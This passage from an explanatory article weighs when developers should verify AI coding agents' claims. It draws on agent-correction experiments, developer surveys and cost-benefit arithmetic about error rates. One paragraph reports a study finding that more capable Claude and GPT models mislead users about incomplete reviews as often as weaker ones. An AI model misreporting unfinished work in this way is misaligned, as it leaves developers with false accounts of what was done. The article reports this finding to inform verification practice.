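Correcting one of Gemma's successful AppWorld runs at a random step lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average, depending on the kind of correction. Gemma succeeded in 69% of runs, so the harm to those runs from applying the most harmful kind to every run would lower the average score across all runs by about 0.10 (0.69 × 0.14). To break even, the corrections would have to fix almost a third of the failing runs.

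Li and colleagues then trained a system on the measured endings. The system estimates the benefit of correcting each step and limits how many successful runs it disturbs. It improved results in all 12 combinations of task, model and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. The gain was 15.8 points on household tasks but only 2.8 in AppWorld, the setting closest to coding. The researchers also tested the method by Zhang and colleagues, which scored within a point of the unmodified agents in AppWorld. Training on so many replayed runs is practical for a company that builds agents, but not for a developer with one project.

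### How much time checking takes

Recent figures for time spent on checking come mostly from surveys by companies that sell development tools. The news site ITPro reports that 81% of developers surveyed by the software company Harness have spent more time on code review since adopting AI tools. Organisations estimated that "invisible work" takes up about 31% of developers' time. Such work includes reviewing AI-written code, fixing bugs and switching between tools, so the share spent on checking must be smaller.

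*Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. The survey found that AI accounts for 42% of the code they commit, or save to a project's shared history. Sonar reports that 48% always verify AI-written code before committing it, and 38% find it harder to review than a colleague's code. According to ITPro, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

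Both companies benefit if checking looks like a serious problem, and people are poor at remembering how they spend their time. Developers may also spend more time on review because they have more code to review, rather than because each change takes longer. The 52% who do not always verify are not necessarily careless, because following the rule means skipping some checks.

People now use AI often enough that even a little time spent checking each claim adds up. Stack Overflow found that 73% of developers who use AI coding assistants or agents do so every day. But time saved by checking less can be lost to repairs later. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software with AI but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release.

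### Whether rising accuracy makes checking unnecessary

As models become more accurate, checking for minor errors becomes a waste of time, but checking for serious ones can still be worthwhile. If 20% of claims are wrong and each check takes five minutes, a developer finds one error for every 25 minutes of checking, on average. At 5% wrong it takes 100 minutes, and at 1% it takes 500, or more than eight hours. A check is justified only if an error would do at least as much harm as losing that much time. With a model that is right 99% of the time, it would be wasteful to check a claim if an error would lose the developer an hour, but not if it could cause a day of lost orders.

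The number of errors can grow even as agents become more accurate. An agent that is right 80% of the time and makes 20 claims a day produces four errors a day. An agent that is right 95% of the time produces ten if the developer relies on it for 200 claims a day. Models that are more accurate on average also do not necessarily report unfinished work more honestly. Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, the more capable Claude and GPT models were about as likely to mislead the user as the less capable ones.

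The errors that remain are also harder to find. More of them are ones the model repeats every time, and readers tend to check less carefully after a long run of correct answers. Both effects lower $d$, the chance that a check finds the error. At 95% accuracy, if checks catch only half the errors, the harm needed to justify a check rises from 100 minutes to 200, even though a missed error does as much harm as before.

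Doing more of the same reading is therefore a poor response to rare errors. As the tool becomes more accurate, the first checks a developer can drop are slow manual ones on claims that would do little harm if wrong. Running the tests and comparing the tool's report with the log remain worthwhile for much longer, because they take seconds and don't depend on the developer's attention.
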